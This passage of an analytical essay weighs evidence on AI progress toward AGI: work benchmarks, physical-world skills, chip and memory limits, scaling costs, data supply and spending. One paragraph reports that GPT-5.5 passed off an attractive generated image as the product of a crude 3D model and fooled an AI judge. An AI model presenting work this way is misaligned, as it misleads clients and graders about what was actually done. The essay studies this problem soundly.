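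Progress on the index has been fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its drafts. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's design was far better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because it had taken a shortcut with the prongs.

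Human parity on this test is roughly 50%, not 100%, because evaluators who had to choose between two equally good freelancers would pick each about half the time. Parity would be higher if evaluators could allow ties. Fable 5 was still far below parity.

The team also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. They tuned the judge on older models until its scores matched the human ones, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, though the 3D model it had built was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, which is the kind of task that AI agents do badly. Companies that use AI to grade such work during training would risk rewarding this kind of deception.

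Time horizons aren't a useful measure for these projects, because models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. They could make some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

AI models also struggle with office work when the information they need is scattered. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

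A model can do most of the work properly and still score 3% when passing requires meeting every criterion. If it meets each of 20 independent criteria 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. Whether the result is useful depends on how long it takes someone to find the three or so mistakes.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

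### Judgement without an answer key

Even experts find some work hard to score. For example, it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and nobody finds out what the alternative would have produced.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests a small part of this skill. A model sees two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 the same month, scored below chance.

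With only 92 pairs, chance alone would typically move a score by about five points. The best model's 60% is therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and the lower scores in November don't prove that judgement is getting worse. But luck can't easily explain the gap between 60% and 77%. There is no evidence here that experts merely share a taste in proposals and that a model could be right to disagree with them, although this is possible.

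METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tests of judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

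Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One would expect this from how developers train models, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A proof checker can score millions of attempts in the time a committee takes to discuss one research plan.

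The gap is clear, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. According to Faisal, METR would have rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests a year ago, while Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which is marked by people, rose sixfold in under a year. The AI agents at Anthropic that beat experienced researchers' ideas for fixing model failures could measure their results, but they had to devise their own methods.

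Developers can make some open-ended work checkable, too. A lawyer can list the facts a memo must mention and the errors that would make it useless, even if she can't supply a program that proves the memo is good. Training on thousands of such lists may teach a model something about good legal work in general. It may also teach the model to satisfy lists, and tests that use the same kind of list won't reveal the difference.

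One result suggests that AI agents' performance depends on more than how easily their work can be checked. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so they can test an idea by timing a training run. They had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. Agents were good value for small gains but fell behind people as the budget grew.

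The models of mid-2026 still ran short of good ideas on this task, even though it was perfectly measurable. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of their suggestions were usable, though many weren't very original. Part of the difficulty may be choosing what to try when each trial is expensive. In mathematics, a model can carry on after 650 failed attempts, but a company can't launch that many products to see which one sells.

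Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by METR's results and that researchers need to do much more work to understand open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz similarly said that judgement is difficult to measure. There are so few tests, most of them less than a year old, that any claim about whether the gap is widening or narrowing is still fairly speculative.

### Cars and household robots

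LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks. Language models passed the bar exam before any machine could learn either skill so easily. He takes this as evidence that the models lack a basic understanding of the physical world, which he thinks human-level intelligence requires.

Self-driving cars now support only part of this argument. Waymo carries passengers in several American cities without a driver. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. Waymo benefits from this result, but the difference is large.

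Waymo's cars learned from far more driving than a teenager does, and they work only in areas that the company has prepared for. They can also ask remote staff for help. A new driver might be nervous at a dark traffic light, but she can cross the junction without waiting for someone else's confirmation. When a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at once that some sat blocking junctions.

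Household robots were much further behind at the end of 2025. The robotics company Physical Intelligence had shown robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in their training data, though not reliably. The robot maker 1X had begun taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid. If a customer wanted a chore that NEO hadn't learned, a company employee could operate it remotely. Homes are harder than roads in some ways, because they are less standardized and a robot has to handle objects that bend, spill or break.

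The usual reply to LeCun is that AGI concerns intellectual work. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine must do housework to count as generally intelligent, and it is conclusive under several definitions of AGI.

It is a weaker answer to his claim about what the models understand. The Remote Labor Index involves no physical work, but it includes floor plans, product models and animation, all of which require a sense of how objects fit together in space. If models do badly at these for the same reason that robots struggle with drawers, then difficulty with the physical world also limits them in some office work. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the index suggests that scaling can at least reduce this problem.

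### Whether uneven ability can be general

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), argue against placing AI on a single scale from less to more intelligent than people. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", combining superhuman skill at some tasks with failures that few people would make. They see general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they argue that measuring it with a single number requires an arbitrary choice of what to count.

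A silly mistake doesn't prove that a machine lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and an alien who tested us only on those could make us look foolish. A brilliant result at one task is also weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. Someone who can prove a famous conjecture can almost certainly plan a seminar, but we know this from long experience of people, which doesn't automatically apply to models.

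*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI using a score out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
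| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but gained none for storing memories. A later model could get full marks for everything else and score 90%, but learn nothing lasting from a year in the same job. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5 and this later model would both get zero. That seems too harsh, because a person with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent, but an employer would probably find the zero more useful than the 90%.

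The method also measures the abilities that psychologists found useful for telling people apart. Nearly every adult who can do advanced mathematics can also notice when a client has asked for the wrong thing. A test for people therefore hardly needs to cover that ability, but it might be the most important one to test in a model.

Uneven ability is therefore a poor argument against generality by itself, since people's abilities are uneven too. The importance of a weakness depends on whether the machine can improve at it and how much other work requires that skill. An agent that can't transcribe music could still do most office jobs, but it would need supervision in nearly all of them if it couldn't judge whether a plausible plan was likely to work.

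## Whether chips, data and money allow scaling to continue

Further scaling might reduce models' weaknesses in open-ended work, but only if developers can keep finding the chips, electricity, data and money for it. Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient deep learning at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they soon won't be able to. In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

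Dettmers accepts that scaling improves models, but objects that each further gain of the same size multiplies the resources needed. For years chips improved fast enough to offset this, so costs rose roughly in line with results. But he says graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most models, stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, chipmakers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic that uses 16, then 8, then 4 binary digits for each number. Going from 4 digits to 1 would allow only two more halvings, and he expects further changes to bring trade-offs rather than clear gains. He thinks improvements in how racks of chips work together will run out in 2026 or 2027.

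### Why memory holds chips back

His physical argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory. Large memories are slow because much of their content is far from the units that do the arithmetic. Akash Network, which sells computing power, cites a measurement by Gholami and co-authors that every two years, chips' arithmetic speed roughly tripled while memory speed rose only 1.6-fold.

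A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, as the engineering blog manishklach notes. It then does about two operations per weight, or 140 billion. Nvidia's H200 can read roughly 5 terabytes a second and do roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second.

- Reading the weights: 70 GB ÷ 5,000 GB per second = 14 milliseconds
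- Doing the arithmetic: 140 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion per second = 0.07 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their speed would save almost no time, but storing each weight in half a byte would cut the reading time to 7 milliseconds.

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With 200 requests, the arithmetic takes 14 milliseconds, the same as reading the weights, so the chip produces 200 tokens in about the time it needed for one. However, the chip also has to read a separate stored record for each conversation, so the bottleneck returns when conversations are long. The bottleneck slows reinforcement learning more than pretraining, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time, whereas pretraining processes thousands of tokens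 of existing text together.

### How much capacity goes unused

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the computing company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his case. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and answering questions often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and results from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were not yet available.

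The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Perfect use of the chips would make training five times as efficient, but nobody achieves it, and even the full gain would equal only about a year of that growth.

The gain looks bigger for running models, but the memory bottleneck causes much of the idle capacity there. In the example with one user, the chip uses 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity because the weights arrive too slowly. Better software can recover some of the idle capacity by grouping requests or compressing what the chip has to read, but it can't make the memory faster. Fu is right that there was room for improvement, but his percentages overstate how much of it software alone could provide.

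### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This counts against Dettmers's claim that meaningful gains were over.

However, a test reported in SemiAnalysis' *Memory bandwidth* partly supports him. Running a large Chinese model cost 2.7 to 3 times as much on the older H200 as on the B200, a Blackwell chip, using a new 4-bit number format. With an older format, the B200 cost about 2.5 to 2.7 times as much as it did with the new one. So without the new format, the B200 would have been only around 10% cheaper than the H200, and nearly all of the gain came from the kind of one-off feature he describes.

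The industry has also dealt with the memory bottleneck by building much more memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. As a result, AI chips used more than 90% of the world's production of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers can't get much more by outbidding other industries, so further growth depends on new factories.

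Dettmers was wrong to suggest that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the pretraining error of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of data. The error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and then showed a huge improvement. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

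The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. He may be right, since there is little test data. But the mathematical results of 2026 don't depend on the curve.

Much of this progress doesn't seem to have required enormous training runs. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. This limit is less than twice what the enlarged Chinchilla in the earlier worked example would need, and a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. Better methods must have contributed a lot to the progress, and Anthropic could still train many of its models with much more computation.

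Dettmers's prediction runs to the end of 2027. A strong 2026 doesn't refute it, but does make an imminent halt look less likely than when he wrote.

### Ord's two arguments about cost

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord first argues that scaling laws are evidence of how badly scaling works. In OpenAI's 2020 law, error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation, and cutting it by 10% takes about eight times as much. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used around 70 times more computation than the model before. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of about three each year, but Ord notes that the next gain still requires multiplying computation by the same amount.

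The figure of a million is somewhat misleading, because the 2020 law treats all error as removable. The later Chinchilla law includes a floor that error cannot fall below, because text itself is partly unpredictable. Under that law, halving the error above the floor takes about 50 times the computation. Ord says the Chinchilla results make scaling look even worse, because the error falls more slowly than the 2020 law would predict, but error has to fall more slowly as it approaches a floor.

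Although fiftyfold is still a lot, Ord doesn't conclude that scaling must fail. He accepts that progress over time has been impressive and that a small improvement in a model could be worth far more than it costs. If a slightly more reliable agent can do a whole job instead of half of one, its value might more than double.

His second argument is that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation for the ability it adds. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains the argument and responds to it. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation per question raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%.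 At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

Developers could at first afford large increases in reinforcement learning because they started from so little. If pretraining costs $100 million and reinforcement learning costs $1 million, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from $101 million to $110 million, or about 9%. Once reinforcement learning also costs $100 million, another tenfold increase raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which nobody could pay for.

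Figures that Kaplan published show that the early stages of scaling brought large gains for the resources they used. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining error | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI improved pretraining for GPT-4.5 and gained 10 points over GPT-4o. It gained 15.5 points with o1 without any improvement in pretraining error. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were clearly worth paying for, which is compatible with Ord's view that they get expensive later.

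Epoch AI mainly doubts the evidence for Ord's figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and each chart has only a few points. Better algorithms could also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure to 100.

Ord also worries that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on long reasoning, which has to be paid for each time the model is used. Epoch AI replies that the price of any given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the total cost. The real fall in price may be smaller, since small models trained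 to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Falling prices are only a partial answer to Ord's argument, because the first system with a new ability can still be expensive. But they suggest the expense would be temporary. If the first AGI cost $1,000 an hour to run and the price fell fivefold each year, it would cost $8 an hour three years later.

A contributor to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* raises the further possibility that the value of the work grows as fast as its cost. If an agent's work were valued at a human's hourly wage, a two-day task would be worth exactly twice as much as a one-day task. The contributor finds this too simple, and it probably is, because a client who needs a finished product may pay very little for half of one.

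### How much text is left

Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. Models already train on roughly 20 trillion to 100 trillion tokens, so the stock is 3 to 15 times as large. If the model and the data grow by the same factor, training computation grows by the square of that factor, so the stock would allow 9 to 225 times as much computation as these models use. If computation grows fivefold a year, it would reach that limit in 1.4 to 3.4 years.

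Developers can stretch the supply of text by reusing it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. That would allow computation to grow another sixteenfold, enough for nearly two more years of growth. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, projects that a model in 2028 will use 2 × 10^28 operations and need 4.5 times as much data as it will have. The projection assumes that the largest runs of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which is hard to check because Kaplan's figure covers most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the largest.

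Running out of text might also matter less than it sounds. Under the corrected scaling law, unlimited text could lower the error of a model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens by only another 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. This estimate extrapolates the formula far beyond the data used to fit it, but it suggests that more of the same kind of text would add little. Good examples of tasks that people seldom write down are scarcer.

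Models can produce some of that material themselves, and Dettmers has helped to show how cheaply. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), Dettmers describes a method that his small team developed with 32 GPUs, and later 96:

1. Pick a function at random from a program that works, and tell a capable model that there is a bug somewhere downstream of it.
2. The model looks for the imaginary bug and usually finds something to improve, such as a missing check or misleading documentation.
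3. Have the model write a bug report based on its changes, then start again from the original program and the report.
4. Compare the two sets of changes, and train a smaller model on the attempts if they overlap enough.

Although nobody checks that the changes are right, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on one company's code can match or beat the larger model that produced the examples, at least on that code.

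This is good evidence that developers can manufacture useful data for programming, but it doesn't show that they can do so for work such as negotiation or choosing a research direction. A model can generate thousands of negotiations, but they will reflect assumptions already built into the model about how people negotiate, and there is no equivalent of a working program to start from.

### Electricity, factories and money

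Power supply hasn't stopped companies from building more AI data centres so far. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Developers can now build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the industry, counted 60 gigawatts under construction in October 2026 and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It is less confident about 2028, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

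Chip manufacturing may limit scaling more than money does. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* says that big technology companies would spend more if chipmakers could produce enough advanced processors and memory.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

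Spending and training computation can't keep growing at their recent rates. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Training computation has been growing fivefold a year, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest training runs need a share of the world's chips that doubles every year. Leading developers still have some room to increase their share, because together they probably used under half of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025.

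Developers have also kept training compute growing by running training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to this, and thinks runs may have to stop getting longer around 2027, because a run that takes too long is out of date before it finishes. Growth would then slow from fivefold to about threefold, unless developers added chips faster.

### Slowing down or stopping short

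A slowdown would delay AGI without necessarily preventing it. The table assumes, for illustration, that AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best models. The first row uses the tenfold growth rate from Google DeepMind's report, and the others assume that some sources of that growth stop contributing.

| What continues | Yearly growth | Time to reach 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
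| Spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms | 10× | 3 years |
| Cheaper chips and better algorithms | 4.5× | 4.6 years |
| Better algorithms only | 3× | 6.3 years |
| Better algorithms at a slower pace | 1.7× | about 13 years |

If chips stop improving and spending stops growing, the last row is probably more realistic than the third, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms. Even then, the wait for 1,000 times today's effective compute is 13 years. It becomes very long only if algorithms also stop improving or if AGI needs vastly more effective compute than that, and nobody knows how much it needs.

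Dettmers's evidence therefore supports a slowdown much better than it supports the claim in his essay's title. He reaches that stronger claim partly by requiring AGI to do physical work, for which he thinks the robot training data will always be too expensive. That part of his argument does not apply if AGI is defined as covering only intellectual work.

He also argues that human brains are as large as they can be, because a pregnant woman couldn't eat enough to feed a bigger brain for both herself and her baby. But the brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows human-level intelligence on very little power. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could supply 95 million brains. If chips running today's kind of network can't reach human level with 1.9 gigawatts or with 50, the problem is probably the network's design or the way it learns.

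A long delay would also give researchers more time to find a better design. If they found one, AGI might arrive before anyone learned whether scaling the old design would have been enough.
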